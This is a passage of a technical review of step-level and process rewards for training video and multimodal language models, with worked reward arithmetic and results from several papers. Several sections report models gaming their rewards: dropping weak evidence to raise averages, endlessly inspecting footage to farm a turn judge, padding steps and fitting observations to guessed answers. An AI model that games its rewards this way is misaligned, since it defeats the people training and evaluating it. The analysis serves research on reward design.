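When the judge picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy was highest with a small weight on the step scores and the rest on the answer. Accuracy rose and then fell as the weight on the steps increased from 0 to 100%, and Chen, Lou and colleagues chose 20%. *ProcessThinker* did best with no direct weight on the answer, but its continuation scores already depended on the reference answer.

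A judge can also reason before it grades. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a short analysis of the image, the problem and the whole solution, then give each step a 0 or a 1. They tested it on VisualProcessBench, where the judge must tell correct steps from incorrect ones, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of step. VRPRM scored 69.2, compared with 62.2 for an earlier judge trained on 400,000 examples. Without the written analysis, VRPRM scored 65.5.

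The analysis raises the time per solution from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds. Grading eight rollouts for each of 10,000 questions, one after another, would take about 47 hours instead of 12.

A judge with a macro F1 of 69 still makes many errors that a model in training could exploit. VRPRM was also trained on continuation labels, so it may miss false steps that lead to the right answer, as those labels do. Chen, Yue and colleagues tested it as a grader and as a selector of the best of several responses, but not as a reward for training. Selection is an easier test because the judge only chooses among responses the model already writes, whereas training makes the model write more of whatever the judge overrates.

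Showing a judge the whole video for every step of every rollout would take a lot of compute, so designers give it only a caption, a short clip or a single frame.

### Checking observations against a caption

*ReWatch-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason in a series of actions and observations. An action names a moment to look at again or an event to find, and the observation describes what is there. Such actions return new frames in *Video-CoM*, but the *ReWatch-R1* model writes both the action and the observation without receiving any new frames, so it can make up an observation.

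Two scores are meant to catch this, both computed by a text-only model, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

- For the observation score, the text model compares each action and its observation with a detailed caption of the video. The score is the average over all the pairs.
- For the reasoning score, the text model tries to answer the question using only the actions and observations. The score is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

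The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\,(1 + R_{\text{obs}} + R_{\text{reason}}) + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct response in the right format earns between 2 and 4, and a wrong one earns 1. Suppose a group of eight contains four wrong responses, two correct ones with full marks on both scores, and two correct ones with zero on both. Their rewards are 1, 4 and 2, respectively, and their advantages are −0.82, +1.63 and 0. Training no longer reinforces the correct answers whose observations failed both checks. If the group had six wrong responses and only one correct response of each kind, the poorly supported one would still get an advantage of +0.5, because its reward would be above the group average.

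Multiplying by the answer reward also means a mostly correct attempt with a wrong answer gets no reward for its observations. If every attempt in a group gets the answer wrong, they all still get zero reward.

Judging takes little compute because Gemini 2.5 Flash captions each video once and the text model then only has to read. The captions average 4,370 tokens, but they can't include everything. If a caption doesn't mention a boy's green coat, the judge may mark a true observation about the coat as unsupported. If the caption gets the colour wrong, the judge will give higher rewards to observations that repeat the mistake.

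The reasoning score is less informative when a question can be answered from its text alone, because the text model may then succeed whatever the observations contain. A quarter of the 40,000 questions used for reinforcement learning came from the dataset of the earlier *Video-R1*. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 multiple-choice questions from that dataset that their cold-start model had answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 68.9% of them right without the video. On questions chosen the same way from their own dataset, which they had filtered to remove questions answerable from the text, it got 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The reasoning score should therefore be more informative on their own dataset.

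The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks and four general ones, with up to 192 or 384 frames per video.

| Training | Reasoning, 192 | Reasoning, 384 | General, 192 | General, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 33.25 | 32.80 | 50.93 | 51.87 |
| Then GRPO without the two scores | 34.86 | 35.59 | 53.93 | 53.37 |
| Then GRPO with the two scores | 35.51 | 35.78 | 54.15 | 54.60 |

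All four averages rose, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. At 192 frames, adding the two scores improved results on every reasoning benchmark by less than a point. At 384 frames, results got worse on two of the five reasoning benchmarks, one by 1.6 points. Gains this small could easily come from chance differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the observations became more accurate, which is the purpose of the observation score.

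### Checking evidence against a clip

Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, argue that the reward in *ReWatch-R1* is biased because it compares observations with a finite caption. They check observations against the video instead. Their model lists its evidence before reasoning, giving each item a start time, an end time and a description. A program cuts out the clip between those times and passes it to a judge. The item's score is the probability the judge assigns to the clip supporting the description.

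The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 117,000 examples of true and false captions. A judge could learn to recognise false captions by their style, so Pu and colleagues wrote the captions in matched pairs. A language model inserted an error into a true caption, such as a wrong number or action, and then corrected only that error. On captions from a separate benchmark, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 63.7% to 72.9%. True captions got an average score of 0.65 and false ones 0.36, so a false caption would still get more than half the reward of a true one on average.

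A model can raise a simple average of these scores by leaving out lower-scoring items. Suppose three items score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, for an average of 0.88. Leaving out the third raises the average to 0.93, even though its description was probably true. Pu and colleagues saw their model exploit this, listing less and less evidence during training with a simple average.

Their correction divides the sum of the scores by a larger number when the list is short:

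$$R_{\text{support}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\max(0.6 + 0.8n,\; n)}$$

where $p_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. One perfect item now earns 0.71, two earn 0.91, and three or more earn 1. In the example, leaving out the third item would lower the reward from 0.88 to 0.84. With this formula, the model listed more evidence during training.

Even with the correction, a model can still earn more by leaving out a weak item. If the third item scored only 0.60, the full list would earn 0.82 and the shorter one 0.84. Beyond three items, the formula is an ordinary average again. *ReWatch-R1* also averages its observation scores, and the number of actions per response fell during its reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but a model avoiding risky observations would show the same decline.

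Pu and colleagues found that the support reward alone didn't improve the model. It encouraged the model to list cautious evidence, and the answers relied more on visual details missing from that list than they did after training on the answer reward alone. The support reward became useful once they added a consistency reward. A second model answers the question from the evidence list without the video, and the rollout earns the consistency reward if the two models' answers match, even if both are wrong. This encourages the model to list everything its answer depends on.

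The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on seven benchmarks from 38.8 to 45.1. Part of that gain comes from the cold start and the answer reward.

### Checking a claim against a single frame

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, reduce the judge's task to one frame. Their model supports its reasoning with claims, each consisting of an object, a box and a timestamp. A program finds the sampled frame nearest to the timestamp and shows the judge the frame with the box drawn on it, along with an enlarged crop. The judge, which also has the question and the correct answer, gives two grades:

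- relevance ($r$), for whether the crop supports the correct answer;
- localisation ($\ell$), for whether the box fits the claimed object.

The reward averages the products over the first three claims in a response, or over all of them if there are fewer:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \omega_i\, r_i\, \ell_i, \qquad \omega_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2 \cdot 2^2}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance in seconds from the timestamp to the nearest sampled frame. A claim with a relevance of 0.9, a localisation of 0.5 and a distance of one second earns 0.40. Because the grades are multiplied, a tight box around the wrong object earns little, and so does a box around the whole frame.

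This design avoids the annotation that *Video-CoM* needed, and it can accept valid evidence that no annotator marked. However, the time factor $\omega$ measures the distance to the nearest sampled frame, whether or not that frame shows the relevant event. If the program samples one frame per second, $\omega$ is at least 0.97 for every timestamp within the sampled range, so only the relevance grade can show that the model chose the wrong moment. The judge that assigns this grade is given the answer, which makes its task easier but might also lead it to accept a crop that is merely compatible with the answer.

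The trained model scored 49.6 overall on V-STAR, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify what happens in a video, when and where. Open-o3-Video, an earlier model that also cites evidence, scored 46.6. The trained model's answers were only 0.6 points more accurate, so the improvement came mostly from locating the evidence. The two models were trained separately, so the result is only indirect evidence that the reward helped.

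### A judge for every turn

All the video rewards so far combine the step scores into one number per rollout, so a good observation in a poor rollout still gets a penalty. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) gave each turn its own advantage and studied the effects in detail.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model works as an agent with a command line and eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound. It can take up to 100 turns per task and can make several tool calls in each. The researchers built 716 training tasks and 81 test tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, with no film in both sets. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work.

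| Task | What the agent does | Average turns before training | How the result is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots for a stretch of the trailer | 22 | By a program |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | 15 | By a program |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 22 | 40% by a program, 60% by a judge |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the video | 87 | By a judge |

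Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the finished work, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judges the individual turns. Flash receives ten turns at a time, with the tool outputs and up to 16 images, but not the agent's private reasoning. It gives +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit, 0 for routine operations and status updates, and −1 for an error or persistent repetition, or it can abstain. Each turn's score is the average of up to three judgments.

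The advantage of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed from the scores of the finished work. In the second term, $r_{i,t}$ is the judge's score for the turn, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the group's rollouts at the same turn number. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the process reward counts.

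Suppose that at turn 12, two of eight rollouts score +1 and the other six score 0. The standardised scores are +1.62 and −0.54 (this study divides by seven when it computes the standard deviation). With $\lambda = 0.5$, they add +0.81 or −0.27 to the turn's advantage. In a rollout with an outcome advantage of −0.54, a turn that scored +1 therefore has a total advantage of +0.27, and a turn that scored 0 has −0.81. Training reinforces the turn that scored +1 even though the finished edit was worse than average.

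Judging in this much detail requires many calls to the judge. Each update used 16 tasks with eight rollouts each. At 80 turns per rollout, three judgments of every ten-turn window add up to 3,072 calls per update.

### The process reward rises while the outcome falls

Zhao and colleagues trained the model for 50 updates in each of three ways: with the outcome reward only, with a fixed process weight of 0.5, and with the same weight reduced to zero partway through. They then ran every test task four times. All scores are between 0 and 1.

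| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

Adding a fixed process reward lowered the overall score from 0.413 to 0.334. The largest loss was on Content Selection, where the model did much worse than before training. Selecting every candidate shot would have scored 0.478, almost the same as the trained model's 0.482.

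The process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.257 with the fixed weight and 0.356 with the outcome reward alone.

The model's behaviour on the test tasks shows how the two came apart.

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
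| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight on the process reward, the model inspected more images and made three times as many tool calls as with the outcome reward alone. It hit a limit on turns, context or output before finishing in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training. Late in training, it often kept gathering evidence until it hit a limit without giving a result, and a missing result scores zero. The average number of turns it took to put a few shuffled shots in order rose from 15 before training to 85 after training with the fixed process reward.

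Inspecting footage is useful, and outcome-only training also increased it, from 32 images to 84. The judge rewarded inspection, which helps up to a point, and the model continued past that point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspection raised task scores early in training but later used up the budget for finishing the task.

The grading scale may have added to the problem. A final message that reports finished work would probably count as a status update and score 0, while another look at new footage could score +1. If four of eight rollouts finish at turn 30 and the other four are still finding useful material, the process term adds −0.47 to the finishing turns and +0.47 to the others, which favours carrying on. This explanation follows from the formula and the scale, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

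The penalty for repetition was too narrow to prevent this. It applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command three turns in a row and got matching output and the judge had evidence that the work was redundant. An agent that checked a slightly different frame each time would avoid the penalty.

The whole run is a clear case of reward hacking in the ordinary sense. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, only Content Selection would count, because the overall score of 0.334 is still above the untrained model's 0.284.

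The fixed weight lowered scores on both Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing compared with outcome-only training. Neither uses an outcome judge, so the fall can't be due to how a judge model scored the finished work.

### Why Fine Cut still gained

Fine Cut is the exception. Outcome-only training raised its score from 0.152 to 0.201, the fixed process weight to 0.239, and the decayed weight to 0.293.

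Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that Fine Cut rollouts mix good and bad turns. They had the turn judge label every turn in one set of the untrained model's test rollouts. On Fine Cut, 17% of turns were positive and 36% negative. On Content Selection, 55% were positive and only 9% negative. They measured the mixture with

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{2\min(n_+,\, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The value is 0 if all the non-neutral turns are of one kind and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. Fine Cut scored 0.651 and the other tasks between 0.297 and 0.390.

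An outcome reward gives the same advantage to all 87 turns of a typical Fine Cut rollout, whether the agent found the right music cue in a turn or misread a tool's output. The turn judge can distinguish good turns from bad ones. The other tasks have fewer bad turns, so this extra information is less useful there.

This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of four task types that differ in many other ways, and the judge that measured the mixing also supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues say only that mixing may partly explain the result. The turn limit may also partly explain the fixed-weight gain. The untrained model already took 87 turns on Fine Cut, so a reward for longer investigation could add few turns before the limit. The fixed-weight model took slightly fewer, at 85. On the other three tasks, it took roughly three to six times as many turns as the untrained model.

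### Phasing out the process reward

If the process reward helps early and does harm later, the obvious remedy is to remove it in between. Zhao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 up to update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

The cube makes most of the reduction happen early. The weight was 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. For the last 20 updates, the model trained on the outcome reward alone.

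The decayed version scored 0.447 overall, the best of the three. It kept much of the closer inspection, viewing 130 images per task, but only 6.2% of its rollouts hit a limit. It also wrote longer reasoning per turn than either of the other trained models. The agent seems to have kept the useful habits after the reward decayed. However, it still made almost twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model, which makes it more expensive to run.

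Almost nine tenths of the process reward's overall gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the two methods were about equal, averaging 0.568 with the process reward and 0.559 without it. For shorter tasks like these, the process reward required a lot of extra judging but barely improved scores.

The comparison between fixed and decayed weights is fairly clean because the decayed run started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs differ only after that point. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after looking at the fixed run's training curves, so the schedule is tailored to that run. They also tested only one fixed weight and one schedule. A smaller constant weight might also have avoided the collapse, as might giving the process reward only to rollouts that produce a valid result.

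They also tried replacing the reward with feedback on every token. The model learned to match the next-token predictions of a frozen copy of the starting model, which was given extra information. When that information was the reference answer, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When it was a suggestion from Gemini 3.8 Flash for the next turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the average rollout shrank to 12 turns. These runs sampled one rollout per task instead of eight, so they used far less data than the GRPO runs. Still, the results suggest that more detailed feedback isn't always better.

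The study covers one 9-billion-parameter model, one domain and one training seed. Repeating each test task four times reduces the noise from sampling responses but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The Fine Cut result is based on 26 test tasks from six films.

The evidence for the harm is also stronger than the evidence for the benefit. Programmatic checks confirmed the losses on Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, but the large gain on Fine Cut depends entirely on Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgment of the finished videos. Human editors could check that gain directly by comparing a sample of the Fine Cut results without knowing which model made them.

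## Combining the rewards: weights, gates and normalisation

After each rollout receives an answer score and a step score, the trainer must convert them into an advantage. It can add the two scores, count one only when the other meets a condition, or compute a separate advantage from each. The method can change which rollouts training reinforces, even when the scores are the same.

### Four rollouts with two scores each

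Suppose a group has four rollouts, two correct and two wrong. Each pair contains one rollout with good reasoning (a step score of 0.9) and one with poor reasoning (0.2). The table shows the advantages under four rules.

| Answer | Step score | Answer reward only | Sum, step weight 0.5 | Sum, step weight 2 | Step reward only if correct, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.27 | +1.39 | +1.25 |
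| Correct | 0.2 | +1.00 | +0.61 | −0.23 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.61 | +0.23 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.27 | −1.39 | −0.98 |

With a step weight of 0.5, the plain sum gives rewards of 1.45, 1.10, 0.45 and 0.10. Training still reinforces both correct answers, but the well-reasoned one about twice as strongly. It discourages the well-reasoned wrong answer about half as much as the other wrong answer.

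If the step weight is $w$, the well-reasoned wrong answer overtakes the poorly reasoned correct one when

$$0.9w > 1 + 0.2w, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

In this group, both advantages change sign at a weight of 1.43. Above that weight, training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

A weight well below 1.43 isn't always safe, because the sign of an advantage depends on the rest of the group. Suppose a harder question produces one correct rollout with a step score of 0.9, one wrong rollout with the same step score, and six wrong rollouts with 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the wrong rollout with the high step score gets an advantage of +0.31, because its reward is above the group mean. This is a problem if a judge overrated the reasoning, since training then reinforces a wrong answer and poor reasoning. If the step score is accurate, the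 model is learning from a nearly correct attempt.

### What a gate on correctness gives up

Giving the step reward only for correct answers removes this risk. In the last column of the table, both wrong answers get −0.98, however good their reasoning looks. The step score still separates the two correct answers, so training still encourages better reasoning.

The gate also discards partial credit. If all four answers are wrong, the plain sum gives the two well-reasoned rollouts +1 and the others −1, whereas the gated rewards are all zero and the group gives no signal. The signal is lost on the hardest questions, where a step-level reward could help most.

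In an all-correct group, the gate is open for every rollout and the step score alone determines the update. Giving the step score a small weight does not make that update smaller. Such groups become more common as training succeeds. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all eight rollouts right 43% of the time. A small, gated step reward can therefore become more influential late in training, when there has been more time for the model to learn the judge's weaknesses.

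### Bonuses for correct answers

Video-R1 was an early video system with rewards of this kind. Feng and colleagues added two bonuses, one for using the order of the frames and one for length:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i + r_{\text{time}} + r_{\text{length}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the ordinary answer and format reward. To set the temporal bonus, the trainer samples responses to the same question with the frames in order and with the frames shuffled. If the model does well enough with ordered frames by comparison, every correct response to the ordered frames earns the bonus. The length bonus adds 0.2 to correct responses of 320 to 512 tokens.

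The temporal bonus gives all the correct responses in a group the same amount, so it can't favour those that used the frame order over those that didn't. It often doesn't change the update either, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and the bonus is 0.3, their rewards rise from 1 to 1.3, but their advantages stay at +1.73. The bonus affects only groups in which something else also varies, such as format, length or a fractional answer score.

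Feng and colleagues nevertheless report a large effect. They had Qwen2.5-VL-72B pick out benchmark questions that require temporal reasoning and check whether the responses used it. With the temporal reward, 75.0% of responses did, compared with 60.2% without it. The bonus should rarely change an advantage, so repeated runs would be needed to show that it caused the whole difference.

A bonus that varies between correct responses avoids the cancellation. Examples are GRPO-CARE's consistency bonus and the visual evidence reward that Luo, Xue and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *When Thinking Drifts* (2025). They wanted to prevent "visual thinking drift", in which the model invents a visual detail early in its reasoning and then reasons logically from it.

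Before training, they gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each video with its question and correct answer, and asked it to list the visual details that support the answer. During training, a text-only judge, Llama-3.1-70B, reads this list and the response's reasoning and decides whether the reasoning uses the listed facts. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i + 0.3 & \text{if the answer is correct and the reasoning uses the evidence} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

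Suppose two of eight responses earn the bonus, two are correct without it, four are wrong, and nothing else differs. Their advantages are +1.24, +0.73 and −0.98 respectively. The bonus moderately favours reasoning based on the evidence, but training still reinforces correct answers whose reasoning is not based on the evidence.

Luo and colleagues designed the check to be lenient, so citing one relevant fact can be enough to pass. This limits the damage from errors in the evidence list, since a valid response that fails the check loses only the bonus. However, a response can also cite one true detail, invent three others and still earn the full 0.3 bonus.

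The trained model beat the base model by an average of 4.0 points on ten benchmarks when both reasoned before answering, but by only about 1.7 points when the base model answered directly. Both figures include the effects of the cold start and the other rewards. Video-R1 is a closer comparison because it started from the same base model and used much of the same training data. On seven general benchmarks, the two models differed by at most 1.3 points. On two hallucination tests, Luo and colleagues' model scored 53.1 and 70.0, compared with 44.2 and 51.4 for Video-R1. The evidence reward may have helped there, although the training sets weren't identical.

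The choice of evidence mattered less. Replacing the question-specific lists with general video captions lowered scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

### When the model can repeat the rewarded action

A gate matters more when a model can collect the same reward several times in one rollout. *Video-MTR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search long videos over at most three turns. In each turn, the model either requests more frames from a chosen stretch of the video or answers the question.

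A request earns 0.5 if the new frames overlap the annotated evidence better than any earlier selection did. Otherwise the model pays a penalty in proportion to the drop in overlap. Each correctly formatted turn earns 0.1. If the model answers in turn $K$, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}}^{K} + \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \sum_{k<K} \left(R_{\text{frames}}^{k} + R_{\text{format}}^{k}\right)$$

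where $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer in the first turn earns 1.1. Without the gate, a wrong answer after two successful requests would earn 1.3, so searching well and answering badly would pay better than answering correctly at once. With the gate, that wrong answer earns 0.1.

Xie and colleagues saw this problem early on when they trained a version without the gate. The model used more and more turns to collect frame rewards, but its answers did not improve. They show this only as a training curve and give no benchmark scores for the ungated version. Their rule that each request must improve on the best earlier one was meant to prevent repetition, but it evidently wasn't enough without the gate.

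The gate doesn't remove the incentive to search too much on questions the model can answer. A correct answer after two successful requests earns 2.3, over twice as much as an immediate correct answer. The three-turn limit in *Video-MTR* restricts this excess searching, but a designer who allowed 50 turns would probably also need to cap the total frame reward.

Training also needed an ungated reward at the start, because the untrained model rarely asked for frames and a gated reward can't encourage an action that the model never tries. When the model requested frames in less than a tenth of its turns, every request earned 1.0, relevant or not. The bonus then fell to 0.5 and ended once the model was regularly making requests in more than half of its turns. Without this bonus, the model settled into answering in a single turn.

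The complete method scored 62.7 on VideoMME and 42.3 on LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos. A multi-turn version without the frame reward scored 58.3 and 37.7. On VideoMME, the untrained model scored 59.5 with the same number of frames, so 1.2 points of the 4.4-point difference come from the version without the frame reward scoring below the untrained model.

Xie and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of the group average. Answers can therefore get negative advantages even when all of them are wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how much signal the same gate would lose under GRPO. The penalty gate in *ProcessThinker*, which uses GRPO, can also leave more groups with tied rewards.

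### Checking perception first

The condition can also be reversed, so that the model gets credit for reasoning only if it perceives the visual input correctly. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this for images with a method called PEARL. Each reasoning question comes with a perception checklist, a set of simpler questions about the image whose answers a program can verify. For a geometry problem, a checklist might ask which two points a line connects.

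The model earns a separate reward for correct answers to the checklist, and the results also act as a gate on reasoning training. If the model fails the check, the trainer stops before training on the reasoning. If the model passes, the trainer weights the reasoning update by how well the model perceived the image.

This gate targets lucky answers. A model that misreads the diagram but picks the right option would pass a correctness gate but fail the checklist. However, the model gets no practice in reasoning about images it can't yet read.

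In an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the checklist reward without a gate gave a clear average gain over GRPO, particularly on geometry and other tasks that depend on close inspection. Adding the gate as the last step gave the best result in the ablation on every benchmark, with an average of 47.9. These are image benchmarks, and for video the checklist would also need questions about when things happen, which someone would have to write for every training example.

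### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

A correctness gate turns the step reward off in groups where every answer is wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead uses step scores only in those groups. Its experiments are on text-only mathematics.

They first measured how often the problem occurs. Sampled eight times per question, their 1.5-billion-parameter model got all eight answers wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard training set, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training. On a harder set, the shares were 82.9% before training and 78.2% after.

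VeriGate leaves groups with both correct and wrong answers to ordinary GRPO. All-correct groups get no step-level supervision, because the model has already solved those problems. When every answer is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and the trainer adds up the scores from that step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

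where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, $S_i$ is the number of steps in that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in the group. Every token in step $j$ gets the advantage $A_{i,j}$, so one wrong response can contain both reinforced and discouraged steps. The sum gives an early step credit for the good steps that follow it.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published scores.

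| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores as the whole reward | 10.0 |
| The same product, with VeriGate's gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate made the largest difference. Using step scores in every group was worse than using none, whether the trainer multiplied them into one reward or kept them separate. Both methods beat training without step scores when the scores were used only in groups where every answer was wrong. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the answer reward to every step score in every group, with weights from 0 to 1. Increasing the weight didn't consistently help, and it lowered accuracy on some benchmarks.

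The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative gains, and a few low scores raise them a lot. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, a set of competition problems.

The model trained on the product of step scores also shows why the gate is useful. On hard problems, its score from the process reward model rose quickly while its accuracy barely changed. A second process reward model, not used in training, scored this model's responses 0.03 on average and VeriGate's 0.14, though both models answered under 2% of these problems correctly.

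VeriGate's formula also has a loophole. If the step scores are positive, it tends to favour responses with many steps and to discourage finishing. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling every summed score in a group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, but this doesn't cover differences in length between responses. Suppose every step scores 0.5, and one wrong response has three steps while another has six. The sum at the first step is 1.5 in the short response and 3.0 in the long one. The first step of the long response therefore gets an advantage of +1.84 and the first step of the short one gets 0, although both steps have the same score. The last step of each response gets −1.22. The program splits steps at blank lines, so a model could add steps just by inserting blank lines.

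The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by normalising the step scores before adding them up. Equal scores then all become zero, and an extra step of average quality adds nothing. A designer who adapts VeriGate for video should probably also normalise before summing.

Video groups can also tie for a reason that doesn't apply to text, which is that every rollout may see the same sampled frames. If those frames miss the evidence, all the answers are likely to be wrong. *FrameGRPO* (2026) therefore gives the rollouts in a group different samples of frames, which can break a tie without a step-level reward. The drawback is that one rollout may score higher than another because it received better frames, and GRPO will reinforce its reasoning anyway.

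### Separate advantages for parts of a response

All the gates described so far for GRPO on video give one advantage to the whole rollout. If the model describes the video correctly and then reasons badly, that advantage is wrong for one of the two parts. *VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the description and the reasoning separate advantages.

Their model writes what it sees between "observation" tags, then its reasoning and answer in separate tags. Each part has a reward

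$$R_{i,k} = R_{\text{accuracy},k} + R_{\text{format},k} + R_{\text{length},k}$$

where $k$ is either perception or reasoning. For perception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the observations, the question and the correct answer, and gives 1 if the observations are sufficient to support the answer. For reasoning, a program checks the final answer. The trainer normalises the perception rewards against the other perception rewards in the group, and the reasoning rewards against the other reasoning rewards. It applies each advantage only to the tokens in its own part.

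Treating the step scores in the four-rollout example as perception scores gives these advantages:

| Answer | Perception score | Perception tokens | Reasoning and answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct | 0.2 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

The third rollout gets full credit for its perception but no reward for its wrong answer. No weighting of a summed reward can produce this result. Ties also do less harm, because the perception tokens can still receive a signal when every answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found fewer tied samples during training than with GRPO.

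They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged accuracy over seven video benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Cold start only | 55.6 |
| Then GRPO without the perception reward | 56.4 |
| With the perception reward, both rewards applied to all tokens | 57.4 |
| Separate advantages, without the length bonus | 57.7 |
| Separate advantages, full method | 58.7 |

The perception reward added 1.0 point and separating the advantages added 1.3. Separation improved six of the seven scores, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. These gains are encouraging but uncertain, because this table has no error margins and equivalent runs in the consensus-frame experiment differed by more than 2 points.

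An extra reward can hurt performance on one kind of task, as the length bonus did. The bonus adds 0.2 when a part is accurate, correctly formatted and within a set length (128 to 320 tokens for observations). It raised the average score by 1.0 point, but removing it raised the score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, from 36.8 to 40.0. Jiang and colleagues found that VSI-Bench questions often need long, detailed descriptions.

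Separate advantages work only if each part's reward is sound. The perception judge receives the correct answer but not the video, so it can check whether the observations support the answer but not whether they are true. A model could guess the answer, write observations to match, and earn both rewards when the guess is right. Comparing the observations with a caption, as *ReWatch-R1* does, would be a sensible addition.

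### Separate advantages for stages

*Reflect-R1* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model that answers a question three times. First, the model watches the whole video, gives an initial answer and retrieves some key frames. Then it answers again from those frames alone, without seeing the initial answer. Finally, it compares the two answers, searches the video again and gives a final answer.

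Apart from a format reward, the three stages have these rewards:

| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 1 | 0 | – |
| Verification from key frames | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final decision | 1 | −1 if either earlier answer was correct, otherwise 0 | – |

The verification reward discourages guessing when the retrieved frames don't show the evidence. Before normalisation, a blind guess among four options earns −0.5 on average, so declining to answer is better unless the model has at least an even chance of being right. The final reward discourages the model from abandoning a correct answer.

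If these rewards were added together, a correct initial answer followed by a wrong final one would earn 1 − 1 = 0, not counting the verification reward. Two wrong answers would earn the same, so the correct initial answer would get no credit. Chen and colleagues instead compare initial answers only with other initial answers, and do the same for the other two stages.

| Training | Initial answer | Verification | Final answer |
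|---|---|---|---|
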